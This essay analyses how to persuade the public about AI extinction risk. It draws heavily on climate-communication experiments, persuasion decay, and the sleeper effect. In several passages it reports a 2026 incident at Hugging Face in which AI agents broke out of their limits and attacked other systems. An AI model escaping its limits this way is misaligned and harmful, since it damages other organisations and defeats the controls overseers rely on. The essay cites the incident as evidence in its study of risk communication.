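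That is better than one might expect for a book with such a title, and it suggests that serious people are willing to discuss extinction. It is poor evidence about the public, though, because people who disliked the book had good reason to stay silent, and those who praised it were responding to a book-length argument. No one asked them what they had believed beforehand, either. Kestin and Soares did ask a Harvard audience that question, and its estimates rose, but those people had chosen to attend.

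In little more than a year, the campaign group ControlAI briefed over 200 parliamentarians on extinction risk, "without mincing words", and built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 11 MPs, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, later sponsored an amendment that would be the first British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, a milder phrase than "extinction". These results show that blunt briefings don't necessarily put lawmakers off, but not that milder briefings would have achieved less.

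The events of September 2026 weaken the argument, made ten months earlier by Trippenbach and colleagues, that the public can't engage with extinction. Axios suggested that the warnings spread partly because a 10% chance of doom sounds different outside AI companies. Insiders can use the figure as shorthand for great uncertainty, but to everyone else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The warnings described extinction in plain language, and people understood them as a familiar kind of safety warning. They also came after an actual break-in, an advantage that campaigners in 2025 didn't have.

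A plainly worded warning can still fail if it leaves out the argument. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, criticised a MIRI advertising campaign that November because it said superintelligence threatens everything we love but didn't define superintelligence or explain the threat. Viewers might confuse the term with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. rcc complained that the advertisement's emotional appeal could only persuade people that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another reader thought the advertisement would work well enough, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone.

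## What has climate communication research found, and does it carry over to AI?

Few experiments have tested messages about AI extinction, and most of them were small. Researchers have studied messages about climate change for much longer, and their largest experiments had tens of thousands of participants. Climate change is a useful comparison because most people learn about the worst dangers of both climate change and AI from experts and forecasts.

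### A small average effect

*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 American experiments with a total of 76,033 participants. In each experiment, some people got a single message or exercise and a control group did not. Messages meant to strengthen acceptance of climate change shifted attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. About 73% of Americans believed in global warming at the time. If 73% of a control group believed in it, an effect of this size would raise the figure to about 76% among people who saw the message.

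Messages meant to create doubt had an effect of 0.29 in the opposite direction, though this figure comes from only 14 experiments. On the same assumption, they would cut belief from 73% to about 63%. Rode and colleagues suggest that people cling to information that gives them hope. Another possibility is that most Americans already accepted climate change, so more people could lose the belief than gain it.

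These explanations lead to different predictions about AI extinction. If people prefer hopeful information, reassurance should persuade more than alarm on AI too, as it seemed to when AI Impacts printed counterarguments under its texts. If the effect depends on how many people already believe, alarm should do relatively better on AI, because most people start with low estimates of the risk.

The effect also depended on what researchers asked.

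| Attitude | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Climate change is happening | 0.12 |
| Climate change is a risk | 0.11 |
| Humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Concern or worry | 0.08 |
| Support for climate policy | 0.01 |

Support for policy hardly moved. Rode and colleagues give possible reasons: climate policies usually require people to give something up, many of the messages argued only that the problem was real, and people also need to see how a policy would help.

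The effects were similar for conservatives (0.07), moderates (0.09) and liberals (0.09), but the samples of conservatives were smaller, and Rode and colleagues call the political comparison inconclusive. They also couldn't identify which type of message worked best. Emotional messages had the highest average effect, 0.17, but that came from four samples, and they advise readers to ignore estimates based on so little data.

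### Testing many messages at once

Messages from separate experiments are hard to compare because the participants and questions differ. A megastudy avoids this by randomly assigning people from one large sample to many messages. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises, which the organisers chose from 36 proposed by behavioural scientists. Each was meant to take no more than five minutes on average. The final sample was 59,440 people in 63 countries, some of whom read a literary passage instead, for comparison.

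| Outcome | What worked best | Gain over the literary passage |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share climate information | "Doom and gloom" messages | 12.1 percentage points |
| Trees planted by doing a tedious task | Nothing | None |

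The belief questions included whether climate change "poses a serious threat to humanity", which is fairly close to what pollsters ask about AI. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, so it had little room to rise. Several exercises affected belief most among people who were uncertain.

In the tree-planting task, participants searched for particular combinations of digits, and the researchers paid for a tree for every page completed. Several exercises made people plant fewer trees than the control group. These exercises also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five exercises appeared to increase planting. Campaigners who save their request for the end of a long video about AI may lose volunteers in the same way.

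Vlasceanu and colleagues built an online tool for finding the best message for each country, but they say researchers should test such results again before anyone relies on them. They report, for example, that telling people about the scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. Romania had only 411 participants, or about 34 per group. If their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be more than nine points. The 63 countries, 11 exercises and four outcomes also give 2,772 comparisons, and some would look impressive by chance alone.

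More recently, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested messages that researchers already considered successful. They first tried to repeat experiments on three highly cited strategies and found only limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six reliably shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and the effects differed little between parties. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

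Researchers had years to refine climate messages, and the best ones still moved people by only a few points. The short arguments in the AI Impacts polls had a similarly small effect, though it was measured on a different scale. A single short message about AI extinction will therefore probably produce small gains, however well it is worded.

Some people who reject climate change can change their minds. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics read either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or an unrelated article. Reading about climate change raised their belief that it was urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect in the meta-analysis. An index that also included policy support, action and donations rose by only 0.07. People who already accept a claim have less room to increase their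 belief in it, which may be why the sceptics' beliefs shifted so much.

### Getting people to act

Messages can increase political action more than they change beliefs, at least when researchers design them to do so. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans and measured climate advocacy. The most consistently effective one described campaigns that had worked and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised a combined measure of public advocacy, such as sharing a video or agreeing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and a measure of political advocacy by six.

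Some of these answers are hard to take at face value. In the control group, 65% of participants committed themselves to attending climate marches, which would be an extraordinary turnout. Goldwert and colleagues therefore also invited people to write letters to their representatives, which the researchers delivered. In the control group, 41% wrote one. An appeal to protect the environment out of patriotism multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which implies an increase to about 47%:

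(0.41 ÷ 0.59) × 1.27 ≈ 0.88, and 0.88 ÷ 1.88 ≈ 0.47

An AI campaign could copy the main idea by showing people what previous letters and petitions had achieved. It would have fewer victories to describe than the climate movement, though ControlAI's work with British lawmakers is one candidate. The Oxford student's hopeful articles were less effective than the frightening one at making people see a risk of extinction, so the result doesn't mean that hope is the best way to do that. People probably need to believe both that the danger is serious and that they can do something about it, and a message that convinces them of the danger may do little to convince them that they can act.

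### The gateway belief model

The most studied type of climate message tells people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues developed the theory behind it, the gateway belief model.

Suppose a woman thinks that 80% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. She reads that the figure is 97% and raises her estimate, which is the "gateway" belief. Since she thinks the scientists know the subject, she becomes more confident that climate change is real and that humans cause it. She then worries about it more, which makes her more willing to support government action.

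Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, measured each of these steps in 10,527 people. Before reading anything, 72% of participants underestimated the consensus, and the average guess was about 85%. The table compares participants who read the 97% message with a control group.

| What people were asked | Effect of the message (standard deviations) |
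|---|---|
| How many climate scientists agree? | 0.47 |
| Is climate change happening? | 0.06 |
| Do humans cause it? | 0.10 |
| How worried are you? | 0.05 |
| Do you support public action? | 0.02 |

People who read the message clearly learned what scientists think, but their own views changed much less. The main criticism of the model is that people can learn the figure without coming to share the scientists' belief. The evidence for the later steps is also weaker than for the first, because researchers can randomly assign the message but not how much each person's view of the consensus changes. Participants who came to see more agreement and also became more worried may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

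Većkalov and colleagues, who include van der Linden, reply that the effect should shrink at each step away from the message. Suppose a fifth of the change in perceived agreement carried over to belief, and half of that to policy support:

0.47 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.047

Even this experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.047. The margin of error for policy support ran from −0.03 to 0.08, which includes both 0.047 and zero, so the result is compatible with both the model and the critics' view that policy support doesn't change. The difference hardly matters to a campaigner, because an effect of 0.047 would be very small.

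Another criticism is that people may resent the message because they feel pressured, a response psychologists call reactance. Rode (2022) describes an experiment in which people who felt more reactance to a consensus message tended to support climate policy less. Van der Linden and colleagues answered that what matters is the message's overall effect on attitudes. The meta-analysis supports them on that point, since consensus messages moved climate attitudes by 0.09 standard deviations in the intended direction across 20 samples, with no detectable difference between political groups. In the 27 countries, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists changed their estimates of the consensus more than others did, apparently because their initial estimates were further below 97%.

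### Speakers, films and short explanations

Conservatives may be more willing to hear about climate change from someone they identify with. In 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale reported on a month-long online advertising campaign aimed at Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers were a conservative, a retired general and an evangelical climate scientist. Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points. The result is encouraging because people saw the advertisements in everyday life, where they could ignore them. But the videos contained arguments as well as sympathetic speakers, and the comparison with people outside the campaign can't separate their effects.

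Other attempts to tailor messages to conservatives have failed. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a large experiment, cites one in which tailored messages did not change American conservatives' trust in scientists. It also cites evidence that scientists seem more expert when they present both sides of an argument. An AI researcher might therefore gain credibility by presenting the case that AI won't cause extinction, though this could also make the audience less worried.

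The climate evidence slightly favours video and images over text. Rode and colleagues found average effects of 0.13 for video, 0.11 for images and maps, and 0.06 for text. The differences could be due to chance, since only eight samples used video, and the videos and texts also made different arguments. The comparison of political videos with their own transcripts is a better test of the medium, and it also found only a small advantage for video. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis* tested different forms of a report on the state of the climate and found that none of them shifted attitudes easily.

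A short text may do better if it explains how something works. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported in 2016 that few Americans could describe the greenhouse effect, in which sunlight warms the Earth and gases in the air trap some of the heat the Earth gives off. Brief explanations increased people's understanding of the mechanism and their acceptance of global warming. A similar text on AI could explain that engineers train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. That would answer the people who told Rethink Priorities that humans will always control AI because humans program it. It wouldn't establish that extinction is likely, because someone can understand this and still expect engineers to keep AI under control.

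Evidence on longer material is thinner. Jessica Nolan found in 2010 that people who watched *An Inconvenient Truth* became more knowledgeable, more concerned and more willing to cut their emissions, but did not necessarily act on that willingness. Brian Webb and Doug Hayhoe reported in 2017 that students at an evangelical college became more accepting of climate change after a lecture by the evangelical climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe. Neither result shows that a longer message works better than a shorter one. Monroe, Plate and colleagues found 959 publications in a search for research on climate education, but only 49 focused on assessing whether the education worked.

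### Ninety-seven per cent and five per cent

Consensus messaging, which tells people how much experts agree, is the climate communication approach least likely to work for AI extinction risk. It relies on experts agreeing almost completely and on people underestimating that agreement. AI researchers disagree widely about extinction risk, and their median estimate of 5% is lower than many people's own estimates.

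Another difference is that 97% is the share of scientists who accept a fact, while 5% is the probability that the typical researcher gives to an outcome. A campaigner could restate the 5% as a share of researchers. If the median answer is 5%, at least half of researchers gave an answer of 5% or more, and "half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe" sounds more alarming than "experts say 5%". Researchers could easily test whether it is also more persuasive.

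Even then, half is far from a consensus. Većkalov and colleagues added a second figure to their climate message, that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but it didn't further increase belief, worry or policy support. They suggest that people already knew roughly what that figure was, or that 88% was too low to convince them. If 12% dissent is enough to weaken a message, 50% would presumably make it ineffective.

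The gateway belief model may still apply to other claims about AI. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* also tested messages about genetically modified food and concluded that perceived agreement affects beliefs on that subject too. Messages about expert agreement have also increased support for beneficial uses of AI. If a survey found that nearly all AI researchers accepted some narrower claim, such as that nobody yet knows how to control an AI far cleverer than people, a campaigner could honestly cite that agreement. This would work only if the public didn't already assume that experts accept the claim.

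American research suggests that a consensus message works partly by making climate scientists seem more credible, especially more skilled, and that this could account for up to about 40% of its effect on belief. Americans doubt AI scientists' trustworthiness and values more than their skill, and hearing that these scientists agree may do little to ease those doubts.

### Harm people have already seen

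Climate campaigners can point to rising temperatures, and in one American poll from around 2020, 44% of people said they had personally experienced the effects of global warming. These effects are milder versions of what scientists expect later, so someone who has sat through a heatwave can imagine a worse one. People can't imagine extinction from AI in the same way, because nobody has experienced a milder version of it.

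In the 63-country trial, making climate change feel closer raised belief more than any other approach tested. This should partly carry over to AI, since the personal stories that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested made even an invented cyberattack feel close. But a danger can feel close without seeming likely. Messages that make climate change feel closer usually describe something already happening in people's own country, so they offer evidence as well as emotional appeal, while a story about an invented AI disaster offers only emotional appeal.

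The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest equivalent AI campaigners have to a heatwave, because it is direct evidence that AI agents can break out of their limits and attack other systems. Messages about it may work like climate messages about observed warming, and the horrified reactions of focus groups in August 2026 suggest that they do. Campaigners still need further argument to get from the break-in to extinction, because the agents damaged one company and threatened nobody's life. The gap is smaller for climate campaigners who show people a melting glacier, since more warming will melt more ice.

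### A newer political divide

In *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, Rode and Ditto (2021) describe party and ideology as two of the best predictors of whether a person plays down climate change. In polling from around 2020, 83% of Democrats thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress, compared with 22% of Republicans, a gap of 61 points. On the risk of AI destroying humanity, Harris and Trump voters were only ten points apart in Politico's poll. The questions differ, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two gaps.

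People who have argued about a subject for 20 years should be harder to move than people who have barely thought about it. One simple way to represent this is to treat an existing opinion as a certain amount of evidence and a message as some more:

new estimate = (weight of opinion × old estimate + weight of message × message's estimate) ÷ total weight

Suppose two people both put the probability of some danger at 20%. The first holds that opinion firmly, with a weight of 50, and the second holds it loosely, with a weight of 5. Both hear a warning, with a weight of 5, that the true figure is 60%, and later a reassurance of the same weight that it is zero.

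| | Before | After the warning | After the reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opinion | 20% | 24% | 22% |
| Loose opinion | 20% | 40% | 27% |

If most people hold their opinions about AI extinction loosely, warnings should change those opinions more than climate messages change opinions about climate, but so should reassurance. The prediction about warnings has some support. Većkalov and colleagues found that their message changed perceptions most among people unfamiliar with it, and the Harvard talk also moved newcomers most. The small effect in the AI Impacts polls is evidence against the prediction, since the participants were ordinary Americans in 2024, few of whom are likely to have had firm opinions.

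In climate research, most messages worked about equally well for Republicans and Democrats, even though the subject divides them, and campaigners can reasonably expect the same for AI. They therefore have less reason to write a separate message for each party than is conventionally advised. However, the partisan divide may be less stable on AI than on climate. The climate experiments took place after the parties had settled into their positions, while their positions on AI are still forming. President Trump has described extinction fears as a hoax, which may shape those positions more than any advertisement, and Republicans who had no strong view on AI extinction may adopt his.

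### Companies that warn instead of deny

Climate campaigners have spent decades answering people who deny the evidence. Doubt had a large effect in the meta-analysis, which suggests that denial can undo a lot of their work. An experiment in 12 countries also found that climate disinformation had a strong harmful effect. Rode and colleagues recommend consensus messages partly as an "inoculation", which prepares people for misleading claims before they hear them.

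Several AI chief executives have warned of the danger rather than denied it, so inoculation against industry denial is less useful for AI at present. Campaigners are more likely to be told that the warnings are marketing, a charge that critics of oil companies never faced. Research on climate messages offers no guidance about a danger that its own producers advertise. The nearest evidence is the finding that about half of Americans thought the AI executives were sincere, although most distrusted them.

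The companies could change their position. Executives who warn about extinction in general may still oppose a particular law, and investors have reasons to prefer reassuring messages. If the industry began to deny the danger, the climate evidence suggests that its messages could be more effective than the campaigners', and people with weakly held opinions about AI would be easy to persuade.

Industry can also influence what people think they should do. The oil company BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which critics say drew attention away from large polluters. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people about their footprint did not motivate them to change. The AI equivalent would be advice to use chatbots responsibly or to retrain, which people in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups already tended to see as their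 own responsibility. Personal habits will not prevent extinction from AI, so a campaign needs people to support limits on the companies.

The poor results on climate policy may be too pessimistic a guide to AI policy. A carbon tax raises petrol and heating prices for the people the message is trying to persuade. Safety tests or a pause in developing more powerful AI would mostly cost companies and their investors, though the public would also wait longer for any benefits. A mock news article about AI's everyday harms slightly raised support for federal regulation, but this is only suggestive evidence about messages on extinction risk.

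### When events move faster than research

The results of climate experiments have stayed similar over time. Rode and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations for experiments from 2012 and 0.08 for those from 2018. The basic message and the audience's reasons for accepting or rejecting it hardly changed over those years.

The results of an AI experiment probably won't stay accurate for six years. Voelkel and colleagues had a journal's approval for their research plan in August 2023 and published the results in January 2026. American concern about AI ending the human race fell by seven points and recovered in less time than that. An AI megastudy on the same schedule could test arguments about chatbots and be published after AI agents had begun breaking into other companies' computers. Repeating shorter experiments every few months would be more useful, even if each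 were less precise.

Broad patterns from climate communication research should carry over to AI better than particular numbers. It would be surprising if a single short message moved most people by 20 points on AI, or if raising belief automatically led people to write to their representatives. The ranking of messages is much less certain to carry over. An appeal to people's experience of AI might have reminded them in 2023 that Siri couldn't take dictation, but three years later it might remind them of the break-in.

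How soon extinction might come also affects how much a campaign can gain from repetition. A climate message that adds two points a year could matter greatly over 20 years if the gains accumulated, although Rode and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether they do. Hubinger and other insiders talk about extinction within ten years, in which case a campaign may get only a few chances to change minds before governments make the important decisions. Većkalov and colleagues say that repeating the same consensus message probably has less effect each time, as people become familiar with it. A campaigner who accepts the short timetable has good reason to prepare material for the next serious incident, when people will be looking for an explanation, instead of waiting for small effects to add up.

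## How long do changes in belief last?

No known experiment on AI extinction risk has measured people's beliefs again days or weeks after the message. Hoes and Gilardi, AI Impacts, the Existential Risk Observatory, Wilson, and Hou and colleagues all surveyed people in the same sitting as the message. So did the Oxford student, Ward and colleagues, and the researchers who tested mock news articles about AI's everyday harms. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience at the end of the same evening. The figures for how far an AI message shifts beliefs therefore all come from the first minutes after it.

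Polls can't show how long a message's effect on belief lasts, because a fall in concern like the one YouGov recorded up to the end of 2024 can have many causes. To measure that, researchers have to follow up the same people and a comparison group, and so far they have done this only on other topics.

### Climate coverage and its critics

Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran the experiment that most directly addresses whether changes in belief fade, in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022). They surveyed Americans four times and randomly varied what each person read about climate change, including news coverage of the science, opinion pieces by sceptics, and news stories about the parties' disagreements. The fourth survey had 2,898 respondents.

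Immediately after reading the science coverage, people had more accurate beliefs about climate change and supported government action more. This was true even of Republicans and of people who had denied that humans cause climate change. Both gains then faded. Sceptical opinion pieces reduced them further, but stories about partisan conflict did not.

Because the researchers controlled what people read, they could separate the effect of time from the effect of reading sceptics. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that science coverage raises belief by six points. Two weeks later, belief is still three points above its starting level among people who then read about gardening, but only one point above it among people who read a sceptical column. Three points of the decline in the second group are then due to time and two to the column.

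Porter said in George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (2022) that articles casting doubt on the science "all but eliminated" the benefits of the earlier coverage. The university also reported that Republicans and climate change deniers were more likely than Democrats to express disbelief after reading a sceptical piece, but this is hard to interpret because the same was presumably true before the experiment.

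It makes sense that sceptical columns did more damage than stories about conflict. Most Americans already know that the parties disagree about climate change, so they learn nothing new from another report of the disagreement, but a column can give them a new reason to doubt the science. If the same holds for AI, a news story in which President Trump and Dario Amodei disagree about extinction would undo less of a warning's effect than an essay arguing that the warning is wrong. But the dispute over AI is newer, and people who don't yet know where their party stands could learn it from a story about the conflict.

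### Effects that lasted longer

Newspaper opinion pieces have had longer-lasting effects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces or none. The subjects included a flat tax, the rail company Amtrak, Wall Street and the treatment of veterans. The pieces moved readers' opinions on their subjects by an average of about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effects lasted at least a month.

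Coppock, Ekins and Kirby ran the experiment on 3,571 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 2,181 people with elite backgrounds. The average initial effect was 0.52 standard deviations in the Mechanical Turk group and 0.28 among the elites, according to the *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects several figures without changing the conclusions. The elites barely reacted to the piece on veterans. The pieces hardly affected opinion on subjects they didn't discuss, so they weren't just putting readers in an agreeable mood.

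The effects lasted a month, but not necessarily at the same size. If half of an effect remains, one researcher might call it "lasting" and another "short-lived", so the share remaining is more informative than either label. In experiments during the 2020 American election, for instance, fact-checks reduced false beliefs by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, and about two thirds of that effect remained a week later.

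The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported a more durable change in 2016. In Miami, 56 canvassers went door to door and talked to voters for about ten minutes each. With some voters they discussed prejudice against transgender people, asking them to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. With others they discussed recycling, as a comparison. Broockman and Kalla surveyed both groups after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. After three months, the voters who had talked about prejudice were still less prejudiced than the comparison group, with little sign of fading. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after hearing arguments against the law.

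Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots told to use an approach similar to the one Broockman and Kalla studied persuaded people less than chatbots told to supply facts. The approach that persuades people most at first may not have the longest-lasting effect. But Broockman and Kalla measured feelings about a group of people, and friendlier feelings may last for different reasons than a higher estimate of extinction risk.

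*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the closest evidence on belief in a factual claim. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence that had convinced them. A chatbot then argued against that evidence for an average of 8.4 minutes, while a control group chatted with it about a neutral topic. In the first of two studies, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

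Costello and colleagues contacted the participants again after ten days and after two months, and belief had not detectably changed since the conversation. The margin of error at two months was about 2.3 points, so the true loss could have been up to a seventh of the original effect. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their initial beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, or three quarters of the original.

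These figures may change slightly, but the main finding looks secure. In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about errors in it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, with samples of 748 and 1,346, and still report that belief fell by about 20% and stayed down for two months. Nyhan, who had no part in the study, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced its results in two experiments.

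| Message | Subject | Time since message | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check | False claims in the 2020 election | One week | About two thirds |
| Newspaper opinion piece | Policies such as a flat tax | One month | Still detectable |
| Chatbot conversation | A conspiracy theory the person believed | Two months | Nearly all, or three quarters if dropouts reverted |
| Doorstep conversation | Prejudice against transgender people | Three months | Most or all |

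The effects of a conversation don't always last. When chatbots argued about ordinary political issues, only about 36% to 42% of their effect remained after a month. Reading can have a lasting effect, though. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes an experiment in which a large volume of balanced facts about elections made Republicans more confident that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free from widespread fraud. Earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had failed, and one would expect Republicans to be especially hard to persuade on this subject.

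### Why some changes last

Petty and Cacioppo expect changes in belief to last longer when they come from effortful thinking than when they come from cues. The conspiracy believers fit this explanation well, because they had to write out their own evidence and then read a chatbot's rebuttal. The Republicans who received many facts about elections fit it too. The opinion pieces fit less well, since reading a newspaper column takes only a few minutes. None of these comparisons is a proper test, which would require randomly assigning some people to think harder about the same message and measuring everyone's beliefs again a month later.

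Forgetting is a simpler explanation for why effects fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes an experiment on inoculation against misleading claims about climate science. Participants read an inoculation message and then, either immediately or about 10 or 30 days later, saw a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about global warming. The researchers predicted that the protection would last 10 days but not 30. Some participants reread the message after 10 days as a booster, and the researchers concluded that boosters aimed at memory make the protection last longer. For AI campaigners, the equivalent might be an email that repeats a talk's main argument two weeks later. It would be cheap, and easy to test by sending it to a random half of the audience.

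Forgetting the arguments can't fully explain why changes in belief fade, because people can also forget the reasons for a belief and keep the belief. Someone might leave a talk thinking that extinction is 40% likely, forget every argument within months, and still say 40% when a pollster calls.

Repeating a claim can make it seem truer even without new evidence. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with people who accept climate science. Claims seemed truer to participants the second time they encountered them, and the effect was about equal for claims that supported the science and claims that disputed it. Repetition is therefore as useful to sceptics as to campaigners. Campaigners who keep quoting a claim in order to rebut it, such as the claim that AI will always do what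 its programmers tell it, may be making it more familiar.

Counter-messages eroded the gains in the climate experiment, and the opinion pieces may have had longer-lasting effects because their readers met fewer counter-messages. Few people who read a column about Amtrak will come across the opposing case the following week, whereas arguments about climate change are everywhere. AI extinction probably used to be more like Amtrak. By September 2026, the news was full of the insiders' warnings and replies to them, so someone persuaded that month was much more likely to hear the opposing case soon afterwards than someone persuaded in 2024, and also more likely to hear the warning again.

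Over years, social reinforcement may matter most to whether a change in belief lasts. In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College in Vermont, many of whom came from conservative families and became more liberal there. When he followed up about 25 years later, most were still liberal, and those who had returned to conservative views tended to have conservative husbands and friends. People choose spouses and friends partly for their opinions, so the study can't show how much these relationships helped the students' opinions last.

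The results on conspiracy theories may not apply to beliefs about AI. A person who gives up a conspiracy theory usually moves closer to what most people around them think, and everyday conversation then helps to keep them there. But a person who becomes convinced that AI will probably kill everyone moves away from the majority. Their friends may tease them, and the chatbot they use every day for recipes will seem harmless. Their new belief will probably fade faster unless they join a campaign or find friends who share it.

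Acting on a belief could also help it last, because someone who has given money to a cause has a reason to go on believing in it. But changes in belief often don't lead to action. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* reports that telling people about the scientific consensus changed their beliefs in the short run but made them no more willing to donate to climate causes or to say that policy action was needed.

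### Forgetting the messenger before the message

A message can occasionally become more persuasive with time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Suppose a man hears the head of an AI company say that AI could kill everyone, and dismisses it as marketing. Six weeks later he remembers the claim but has forgotten who made it. He has therefore lost his reason for dismissing it, so it affects him more than it did when he heard it.

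In a well-known study published in 1951, the Yale persuasion researchers Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed either to a source the students trusted or to one they didn't. One article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources were more persuasive at first, but their advantage had disappeared after four weeks. Agreement had fallen among students given trusted sources and risen among those given distrusted ones.

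Later researchers often failed to find the effect, partly because it occurs only under particular conditions. In a 2004 meta-analysis of the available experiments, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that persuasion increased over time when the arguments were strong and the reason for distrusting the source had also made a strong impression at first. Weak arguments don't persuade people even after they forget the source, and forgetting the source changes little if people never minded it much. The increase was larger among people who were able or motivated to think about the message, and when people learned about the source after the message rather than before it.

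The order matters because people who distrust the speaker from the start can discount each argument as it comes. People who begin to distrust the speaker only at the end have already taken in the arguments and must separately remember to discount them, which is easy to forget.

Warnings from AI executives meet some of these conditions. Three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and the claim is hard to forget. But news stories usually name the executive first, which makes a sleeper effect less likely than naming them afterwards, and often quote only the conclusion. A sleeper effect is more likely after a long interview than after a headline, and more likely still after an anonymous video whose viewers learn at the end that an AI company paid for it.

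On the Bayesian view, the man who forgets the source is making a mistake. In the earlier example, a listener rightly stayed at 10% after an executive's warning. If she later misremembers the warning as coming from a scientist, she will move to 25% without having received any evidence. Similarly, if a company says its systems are perfectly safe, people may scoff at first and later half remember that someone had shown AI to be safe.

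Forgetting also weakens the case for choosing a trusted messenger when the goal is lasting belief. A respected scientist's advantage over a distrusted executive may be smaller after a month than in a survey taken on the day.

### Six points a month later

A simple way to describe fading is to assume that an effect halves at regular intervals:

effect(t) = initial effect × 2^(−t/h)

Here *t* is the time since the message and *h* is the half-life, the time the effect takes to halve. Take a message that raises people's average estimate of extinction by six points, which is roughly what Kestin and Soares measured at Harvard. If the half-life is one week, the effect after 30 days is:

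6 × 2^(−30/7) ≈ 0.3 points

If the half-life is 30 days, three points remain. The last column of the table shows the case where two of the six points are permanent and the other four fade with a half-life of one week.

| Time since message | Half-life of one week | Half-life of 30 days | Levels off at two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 days | 3.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 14 days | 1.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
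| 30 days | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 90 days | less than 0.01 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

In practice, the decay often levels off. One likely reason is that an average combines people who forget the message within days with people who build it into how they see the subject. The effect of the fact-checks shrank by a third in a week. At that rate, it would halve about every 12 days and only about 17% would be left after a month, whereas about 40% of the political chatbots' effect remained. This is only weak evidence of levelling off, because the messages and subjects were different.

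Researchers can't distinguish steady decay from levelling off with a single follow-up. In the last column, the effect falls from six points to four in the first week. A researcher who stopped there and applied the formula would predict almost no effect after three months, but two points would remain.

The number of people who must finish a short clip to match one person at a talk also depends on the half-life of each effect. In the earlier comparison it was six, at one point each. If the clip's effect has a half-life of one week and the talk's has a half-life of 30 days, then after 30 days the clip's one point has shrunk to about 0.05 and the talk's six points to three, so it would take nearly 60 people. If the half-lives were equal, it would still take six. Petty and Cacioppo's model gives some reason to expect the talk's effect to last longer, but nobody has measured either half-life.

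Repetition can make up for some of the fading. If a message adds one point each time and people see it every 30 days, the total just after each viewing approaches a ceiling:

1 ÷ (1 − share remaining when the next message arrives)

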